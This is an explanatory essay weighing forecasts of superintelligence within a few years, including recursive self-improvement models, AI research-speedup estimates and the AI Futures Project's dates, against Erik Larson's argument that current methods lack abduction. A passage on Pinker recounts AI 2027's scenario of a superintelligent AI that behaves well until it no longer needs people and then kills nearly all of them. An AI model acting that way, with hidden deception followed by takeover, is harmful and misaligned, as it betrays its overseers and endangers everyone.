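# Superintelligence forecasts and the argument that current AI methods will not reach human-level reasoning

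## What the two sides claim

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Researchers, forecasters and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is close to building it, and about whether current methods could produce it at all. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson wrote that futurists insist machines will soon outthink the most gifted people, but that nobody is on a path to such machines or knows where the path might be. His publisher's summary, reprinted by the library service LibraryAware, contrasts futurists, who are certain, with engineers, who "have no idea how to program human reasoning".

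The side forecasting superintelligence has since become much more specific. In *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He was head of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. He had previously run the US government's AI Safety Institute and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

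These two positions do not directly contradict each other. Larson was talking about methods and set no date. Christiano estimated the odds of superintelligence by a particular date and put them below even.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else. Some definitions of AGI are less strict. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), cites one from Google DeepMind, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition covers most tasks instead of nearly all, and compares AI with humans in general instead of skilled ones.

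Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forecasters now call this loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* formally defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

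Descriptions of superintelligence differ on how far it would surpass humans. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams quotes him worrying about a system "1,000 times smarter" than humans in every field. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), published in Newsweek, defines superintelligence as AI with intellect beyond human capability, which a much smaller lead would satisfy.

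The US government has added a usage unrelated to either. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, which is the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. A program that recommends films would seem to qualify. A US government document about "SI" may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence.

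Human-level reasoning is harder to define. Reasoning includes deduction (working out what must be true if the premises are), induction (inferring a general pattern from observed cases) and abduction (guessing what would explain a surprising observation). Larson illustrated abduction in FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, an interview about his book, with the example of someone who sees wet streets and supposes it has rained, then drops the idea on finding a broken fire hydrant. In the plainest sense, a machine reasons at human level if it does all this about as well as a capable person, including in situations that are new to it.

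People judge whether a machine reasons as well as a human in two ways. Some compare only the results, as Turing did in his 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Others also require the machine to reach its answers through something like human thought. Larson told FARSIGHT that Turing's test still holds, and that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him.

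Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level" a shifting and vague standard. They say it shifts because people stop treating a skill as the mark of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess, and that it is vague because there is no neutral rule for combining strengths and weaknesses. For example, a hypothetical system might score 2.0 on mathematics and 0.3 on coping with unfamiliar surroundings, where an ordinary person scores 1.0 on both. With equal weights, its average is 1.15, which is above human level. If coping with unfamiliar surroundings gets 70% of the weight, the same system averages 0.81, which is below human level.

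### How a definition moves a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called "AI 2027", forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). The first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

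So the same people, on the same day and with the same evidence, expected one kind of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and gave close to even odds on the other. A headline reporting either forecast would be accurate. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects that month's revised forecasts and has a section headed "Time Until What?". It lists Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030, which is compatible with the one-in-three chance within a year that Patel's guest gave.

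### Written rules and learned behaviour

Larson's phrase about programming human reasoning suggests an engineer writing instructions, which is how AI researchers worked for decades. They wrote explicit rules for what a program should do in each relevant circumstance, so anyone who could read the code could follow why it did what it did. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis, describes such systems as good at proving theorems and ineffective in most other domains. Larson says in the FARSIGHT interview that they fail because a street or a conversation has too much context. A program needs rules to decide when its other rules are relevant, and soon there are too many rules to manage.

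Engineers build a neural network by setting up a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for adjusting them, rather than by writing rules for the task.

To build a spam filter in the older style, an engineer lists suspicious words and gives each a penalty. In the newer style, she collects many emails that people have marked as spam or not spam and uses them to train a neural network. The network computes a score for each email, and the training procedure measures how far the score is from the right answer and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the filter works, even on new emails. Nobody has written down what makes an email spam, and it is hard to work out from the parameters.

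Engineers who train a network do not program particular skills into it, so their inability to write out human reasoning as rules does not show whether training could produce it. Larson's claim therefore also depends on his premise that learning from past examples is the wrong kind of inference for general intelligence.

### How developers build a current system

Today's leading systems start as language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text. The developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that does come next, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average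 penalty. A network whose parameters capture some grammar and geography will predict better, so training pushes the parameters towards capturing them, even though no one supplies lessons in either.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, usually comes next. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. This works most readily where a computer can check success, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a program against its tests. A computer can't check good manners or helpfulness this way, so developers rely on people's judgements of the model's answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent.

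In a reposted interview transcript, *We are near the end of the exponential*, the speaker treats text prediction and reinforcement learning as two objectives of the same kind, each of which can keep using more computing power. In his view, the important factors are the amount of computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that scales, while clever new methods matter little. This directly contradicts Larson's position that the field lacks a new idea.

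A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the written steps like scratch paper. To compute 17 × 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns of writing that tend to lead to correct answers. These can include trying a special case, checking a line or abandoning an approach, and engineers don't have to specify them.

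Finally, developers connect the model to tools. A surrounding program finds commands in the model's output, such as running code or searching for a phrase, executes them and adds the results to the text. The model continues from there, and the cycle can repeat many times. "Current methods" therefore includes reinforcement learning and tools as well as text prediction. An argument that text prediction cannot produce some ability may not apply to a model that is also trained with reinforcement learning and can use a proof checker, so anyone who uses it against current methods has to show that it does.

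### Three sceptical claims

Some sceptics doubt that machines could ever reason as humans do, whatever the method. Larson is not one of them, though readers often think he is. "I don't mean to say that it's impossible," he told FARSIGHT, reasoning that nature has developed general intelligence and people should eventually manage the same. *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case*, a review in The Wire Science, also describes him as disputing the inevitability of true AI, not its possibility. The New Atlantis reviewer comes closer to an objection in principle. He thinks Larson focuses too much on logic, and argues that understanding a story or deciding how to live goes far beyond anything formal, but he does not prove that no machine could do these things.

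Larson claims that current methods will not reach human-level reasoning. He argues that learning from prior observation cannot cope with real novelty, and that human-level AI is a "scientific unknown" that depends on fundamental breakthroughs.

A separate claim is that superintelligence will not come soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and Arvind Narayanan among those who hold it. These sceptics accept that AI is improving fast and do not assume that human abilities have a mysterious basis that machines could never share, but they doubt that the next few years will bring what the forecasters expect.

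Of the three claims, only the strongest implies the other two. If machines cannot reason like humans even in principle, then current methods will fail and so will any later ones. But current methods could fail and a new one succeed next year, so Larson's claim implies "not soon" only if breakthroughs come slowly. Someone can also believe "not soon" while thinking that today's methods will reach human-level reasoning after thirty more years of work. Short denials often leave unclear which claim is meant. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," which could rest on any of the three.

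### Direction, speed and scale

Williams similarly divides the forecasters' case into three predictions. The first is that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade.

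He points out that each prediction combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Direction is where AI is heading, such as towards doing its own research. Speed is how soon and how fast the change will come. Scale is how large the result will be, for example AI slightly better than a good scientist or Wang's thousandfold gap. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in the 2040s, with modest effects, agrees with the forecasters only on direction.

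Two months before his interview with Patel, Christiano, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), called his own forecast "extremely uncertain" and wrote that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. Patel, talking to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, insisted on evaluating each part of the fast-progress argument separately. For example, a person could accept that AI research is easy to check, which would make it well suited to reinforcement learning, but reject the claim that automating it could squeeze four or five years of progress into one.

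Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. That fits the sceptics he has in mind, but Larson argues that current methods are not heading towards general intelligence at all.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

No test result could establish that machines are incapable of human reasoning in principle, because a later system might succeed where today's fails. A machine that did everything people do would refute the claim for anyone who judges reasoning by its results, but those who judge it by process would still want an explanation of how the machine works and a theory of what thinking is.

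Larson's claim about methods is easier to test. Good tests are tasks that require a new idea and that a system cannot have met in training. Larson named two in the FARSIGHT interview: holding a conversation with real understanding, and controlling a robot or vehicle in an open environment such as a Manhattan street or a rural road. Unfamiliar puzzles and unsolved mathematical problems can also serve as tests. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude, and Williams reports that others have since independently verified it. How much such a proof counts against Larson's claim depends partly on whether success in mathematics, where a computer can check the work, carries over to areas where nothing can check it.

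Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into single results. They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. In their view, a system can make a silly mistake and still have outstanding general intelligence, or score brilliantly on one type of task without having broad abilities. Patterns across many different tasks are better evidence, as are failures that persist while systems improve at everything else.

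Testing claims about speed requires measuring how quickly the tasks that AI can complete are getting longer, and how much faster AI companies progress when their own systems do part of the research. The past record of forecasters and sceptics also matters, since both sides are asking people to trust their judgement about dates. Claims about direction can be tested less precisely, by finding out whether AI's share of AI research is growing and across how many kinds of work.

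Claims about scale are the hardest to test in advance. No existing system exceeds the best humans at virtually everything, so nobody can measure how far such a system would surpass them or how it would affect an economy. Forecasters have to extrapolate instead, and the most direct evidence would come only after one was built.

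## The argument for superintelligence within a few years

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon argue that AI capable of improving AI would start a process that speeds itself up. They combine this argument, which dates from 1965, with measurements from 2026 of how much AI already speeds up research at the companies that build it.

### From Good to Bostrom

Good's claim that his machine could design better machines follows almost directly from how he defined it, but the definition doesn't specify how much better each new design would be or how long it would take. If the difficulty of designing better machines grew faster than the machines' intelligence, progress would slow and there would be no intelligence explosion.

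Irving John Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first one would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes today's systems quite well. He also thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought.

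In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that nobody could prevent it, since every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever makes it first.

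Vinge explained the expected speed with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests variations in the real world over many generations. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would outpace humans in the same way.

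But Vinge didn't think speed was enough. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He also thought the forecast could fail if brains were far more powerful than people assumed and computer hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

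Vinge had based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Kurzweil, an inventor, used the same trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) to calculate when computers would match the brain's computing power. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by the computing speed $1,000 would buy. That speed had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling about once a year by 2001. He estimated the brain's computing power as 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second per connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If the trend continued, $1,000 would buy that much around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

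Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power have little effect on the forecast date. If computing power per dollar doubles every year and the brain is ten times as powerful as Kurzweil supposed, the date would come only 3.3 years later. Kurzweil agreed with critics that exponential growth ends for any single technology, but he expected a new technology to take over each time, as integrated circuits had taken over from separate transistors.

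Software is the weak point, as Kurzweil partly recognised. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design. In his later book, he put the singularity at about 2045 and argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he never compared that growth with the hardware trend in years, so the argument does not show that the software would be ready on time.

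Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* moved the discussion from when to how fast. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, humans supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, every improvement increases the effort behind the next one. Bostrom called the transition from human level to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

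A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for the faster transitions weak. The reader wrote that spare hardware and ready-made content could make early progress easy, but that developers had probably already used up these one-off gains. The case then depends on a huge increase in optimization power. Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly framed Good's idea as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", which means using intelligence to get more intelligence. Neither framing includes numbers that could be used to estimate when superintelligence will arrive.

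### From coding to all intellectual work

Today's forecasters replace Good's single step with four. First, AI takes over programming at AI companies. Second, it takes over the rest of AI research, including research taste (the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth trying). Third, research speeds up, and each better system speeds up work on the next. Fourth, the gains spread from AI research to all other intellectual work.

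The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, told this as a story. Its title is misleading about when its authors expected an intelligence explosion. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028 while the team was working. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. Alexander's median was later, and he suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at the 80th percentile for speed.

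In the first step of the argument, the forecasters assume that AI's help with coding will keep growing at roughly its recent rate. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead showed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how this assumption produces a date. They define an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

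Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For (uplift − 1) to grow from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the assumed starting uplift and doubling time. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought these figures too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 puts the Automated Coder in about May 2029. Starting from 2 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, puts it in November 2027.

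The second link depends on research taste improving with training, as coding has. A computer can test a program in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take months of experiments. People who think that AI research is mostly easy to check expect reinforcement learning to improve research taste too. If they are wrong, a company could have an Automated Coder and still depend on human researchers to decide what it should code.

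In the third step of the argument, the forecasters assume that extra research effort produces enough progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. A small model shows how much the forecast depends on this assumption.

### When feedback runs away

Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software capability is how much useful work AI can do on a fixed amount of hardware. If *r* is 1.5, doubling total effort produces one and a half doublings of capability.

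Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Suppose that AI does the research, so that monthly effort grows in step with capability, and that working in parallel carries no penalty. After one doubling, research goes twice as fast. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times the work at twice the pace, so it lasts 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

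| *r* | Factor per doubling | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 6.0, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | over 12 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. In all three rows, each doubling takes more work than the last. With *r* = 1.5, it takes 1.59 times as much, but the AI doing the work has become twice as productive, so progress speeds up. Progress slows with *r* = 0.8, because each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and productivity only doubles.

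In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls as capability grows when *r* is above 1 and rises when *r* is below 1. Kurzweil's essay has its own feedback model, in which computing power is proportional to knowledge and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This feedback corresponds to the middle row and produces steady exponential growth. He gets a rising growth rate only by adding spending that also grows exponentially.

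With *r* = 1.5, the doubling times shrink and add up to 6 / (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. Taken literally, the formula implies that capability would become infinite at that point, which is physically impossible. The twentieth doubling would take about two days, and the thirtieth about five hours. But training runs and experiments take time, a given computer can perform only so many operations a second, and there must be some limit to how much useful work a program can get out of each operation. Long before month 29, *r* would drop or effort would stop keeping pace with capability, and the curve would flatten. Lifland and colleagues changed their model in August to include the training needed to apply a software improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

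In this model, a runaway is therefore a burst of rapid progress that stops at an unknown level of capability. If it stopped after three doublings, AI would be eight times as capable. Whether that would be superintelligence depends on how capable AI was at the start and on how an eightfold gain in software changes the range of tasks AI can perform, which the model doesn't cover.

It is also hard to tell early on whether a runaway has begun. Progress accelerates with *r* = 1.1 and slows down with *r* = 0.9, but the first two doublings take 11.6 months in the first case and 12.5 in the second. Errors in measuring capability could easily hide a difference that small.

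The assumption about parallel work also matters, because twice as many AI researchers may not get twice as much done if they repeat each other's work or wait for the same computers. If doubling their number multiplies effective effort by only the square root of two, about 1.41, the factor for *r* = 1.5 becomes 1.59 / 1.41 = 1.12, and progress slows. In that case, a runaway occurs only if *r* exceeds 2.

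### The AI Futures forecasts of November 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that SAR was likely in 2027 and that TED-AI had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed down. These dates were much earlier than the ones it had published in August. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

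They then used six methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. One uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The table gives the results.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line until AI has the research taste required | July or September 2027 |
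| Continue the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a toy model by Tom Davidson that assumes software improvements alone can cause a runaway | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

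Some of the dates differ because only some of the methods include feedback, in which automation speeds up further automation. The full model includes it. The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its present pace, and the extrapolations of staff reports and automation levels also leave feedback out. The runs of the full model that match the November speedup also tend to start with better research taste, so they need less further improvement. In the median run, research taste already equals a median human researcher's by September 2026.

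Other differences come from assumptions about the recent past. The ECI method gives December 2027 if staff reports of their own speedup are accurate. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole speedup must have happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the date moves forward to July. For the full model, Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026. The remaining runs had slower growth and gave later dates.

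Six methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate evidence. They draw heavily on evidence about one company, including METR's estimate, staff reports and Anthropic's own figures on automation. If that evidence exaggerates how much AI contributes, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, before they had settled why their August model had been so wrong. Their dates had already been getting earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

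### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, published her own interpretation of it four days before the AI Futures update. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must be working roughly ten times faster.

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from using more computing power to train each model. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must more than double for total progress to double. For example, if each source used to contribute half of the total and computing power still contributes the same amount, the contribution from algorithms must rise from one half to one and a half, or three times as much. Cotra put this multiple at 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size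 of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing power. If computing power stays on its old trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. She raised the labour requirement to about ten times because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

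Cotra compares this speedup to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. If the faster researchers soon build AI that speeds them up even more, and the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation is naive because the assessment measured a speedup, but Cotra had to assume that it would compound.

Her own formula shows how much the argument depends on that assumption. If the two sources contribute equally, doubling the old rate of progress takes three times the algorithmic progress and nine times the labour. Quadrupling it takes seven times the algorithmic progress and 49 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI could perhaps provide that much labour, since companies can run more copies of a model and newer models do better work. But much of the gain is lost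 in the feedback loop, because roughly ten times the labour only doubles progress.

### Whether computing power holds research back

Karthik Tadepalli largely agreed with METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why he became less comfortable with that position. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not a big part of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

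Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. That would account for part of the acceleration Cotra attributes to labour. It would also mean the acceleration depends partly on buying hardware, and a company can't keep buying hardware faster just by having smarter AI.

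Tadepalli also doubts the large speedups that staff report. On his assumptions, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. He suspects few of its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its staff about similar trade-offs, and he calculates that their answers imply a speedup of about 1.3 times. He expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

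According to a wiki about Alexander's blog, *AI 2027* responds to the worry about computing power by arguing that smarter researchers use it more efficiently, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would therefore still be five times as fast as before.

The arithmetic is right, but it starts from the tenfold increase in algorithmic progress, which is the disputed part. In Cotra's formula, with experimental computing power held fixed, doubling labour multiplies research output by only 1.41. This is the same penalty that raises the threshold for a runaway to *r* = 2. The reply is strongest if cleverer researchers can also learn more from each experiment, and the scenario's defenders claim there are ways to do this.

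Google DeepMind's recent recovery gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models, but the latest Gemini models have closed much of the gap between the companies' public models. If AI assistance already determined who makes the fastest progress, it is hard to see how a company with weaker internal models could have gained on them. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

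### From AI research to everything else

Even full automation of AI research would not establish the last step in the argument, from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli's main objection to the AI Futures forecast is that its model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later dispute this, arguing that progress at this step depends on things outside the AI company, such as collecting data in other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings shouldn't change their minds about what comes after. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm side.

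The forecasters reply that an SAR could work on the bottleneck by looking for ways to learn from fewer examples, or by building simulated workplaces in which models practise law or management. If human researchers have found general training methods that improve many skills at once, better researchers should find more of them. This is reasonable, but a speedup in AI research is only indirect evidence for it. The AI Futures forecasts reflect some of this doubt, since the group is less confident of TED-AI by the end of 2027 than of SAR.

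*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with AI 2027's darker ending, in which a superintelligent AI behaves well until it no longer needs people and then kills nearly all of them. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, had already doubted such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he objected, among other things, to treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can keep adding to until it can solve any problem. He described intelligence as a collection of abilities that each rely on knowledge of a particular subject. People get that knowledge by testing explanations against the world, which a computer doesn't do merely by running faster.

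This objection does not much weaken the first three links, because they require only that AI get better at AI research, which could be one of Pinker's separate abilities. TED-AI is defined by performance on tasks, so it doesn't depend on a single quantity either. The objection is stronger against forecasters who treat a rise in one score, such as the ECI or the single capability number in the feedback model, as a rise in every ability. If Pinker is right, *r* could be well above 1 for AI research while ability in other fields improves slowly. Forecasters can reply that a single language model already writes code, translates and answers medical questions, so its abilities are less separate than Pinker's description suggests.

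Physical experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a drug project spends 80% of its time on analysis and planning and 20% waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. If AI made the analysis and planning ten times as fast, the whole project would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast, unless AI also shortened the waiting.

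The best reply, drawn from Vinge's comparison with evolution, is that simulation can replace some of the trials. A more intelligent scientist may also need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. How much either helps depends on the field. Engineers can simulate a bridge accurately because they know the relevant physics, but nobody understands human biology well enough to replace a clinical trial with a simulation.

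These delays affect what superintelligence would accomplish more than when it arrives. TED-AI has to be better than top experts at their work, and even the best drug researcher has to wait for trial results. Even if a company built TED-AI in 2027, which the AI Futures Project thinks is quite possible, the first medicine it designed might still spend years in testing.

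## The argument that nobody knows how to program human reasoning

Forecasts of faster AI research assume that the research is heading towards general intelligence, which Erik Larson denies in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that human intelligence depends on abduction, that nobody knows how to program abduction, and that AI researchers have automated only deduction and induction.

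### Inferences about a wet street

Deduction, induction and abduction can be explained with three statements: rain makes streets wet (a rule), it rained last night (a case), and the street is wet (a result). Each kind of reasoning starts from two of these statements and infers the third.

If she knows the rule that rain makes the street wet, and she heard rain in the night, she can deduce that the street is wet without looking. If she has never thought about the rule but repeatedly notices that the street is wet after rain in the night, she can infer it by induction. If she knows the rule, slept soundly and sees the wet street, she can guess by abduction that it rained. That guess may be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry or a burst water main could also have wet the street. *LLMs for theory-building*, a post in the Squishy Computer newsletter, explains the same pattern with a bag of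 white beans, an example that goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

Peirce gave abduction roughly this form in a lecture of 1903:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This would be a fallacy if it were meant as a deduction, because "if A then C" and "C" do not together prove A. Peirce claimed only that it gives a reason to suspect A, which further observation can strengthen or remove.

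The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed in 1958 that A already appears in the second line. Somebody has to think of the rain before they can apply the schema to it. The schema therefore covers taking a hypothesis seriously but not inventing one. Peirce observed that a physicist facing a new phenomenon could in principle consider trillions of hypotheses, yet gets close to the right one within about a dozen guesses. He attributed this to an instinct.

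### Larson's premises

Larson's argument runs as follows:

1. Everyday reasoning, including the understanding of ordinary language, depends on abduction.
2. Rule-based AI mechanised deduction, and machine learning mechanised induction.
3. Neither deduction nor induction, nor any combination of them, yields abduction.
4. Nobody has a theory of abduction that an engineer could turn into a program.
5. So success on narrow tasks is not progress towards general intelligence.

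Larson supports the claim about everyday reasoning with examples, several of which appear in The New Atlantis. Copernicus put the sun at the centre with little new data to support the idea. Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin works out from a strange voice and a body stuffed up a chimney that the killer was an orangutan. Following Peirce, Larson thinks ordinary people reason this way all day, even when they recognise an azalea. The reviewer adds a sentence from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Most listeners never notice that "it" could refer to the bathtub.

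Larson calls machine learning "automated induction" because everything a system learns has to be in its data, and because features that occur often count for more than rare ones. In his example, someone posts "Get me some sunscreen!" during a blizzard, and an advertising system that has learned from word frequencies offers sunscreen, where a person would see the joke and offer warm socks. He also borrows Bertrand Russell's fable of a bird that expects to be fed every morning because it always has been, but is killed on Christmas Eve.

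Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* discusses the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's question of whether an alligator can run the 100 metre hurdles. With older methods, engineers could write down facts about alligators, legs and hurdles and let a program deduce the answer, but they would need to do the same for everything else a child knows. A program that counts words on the web would have little data to use, because hardly anyone mentions alligators and hurdles together.

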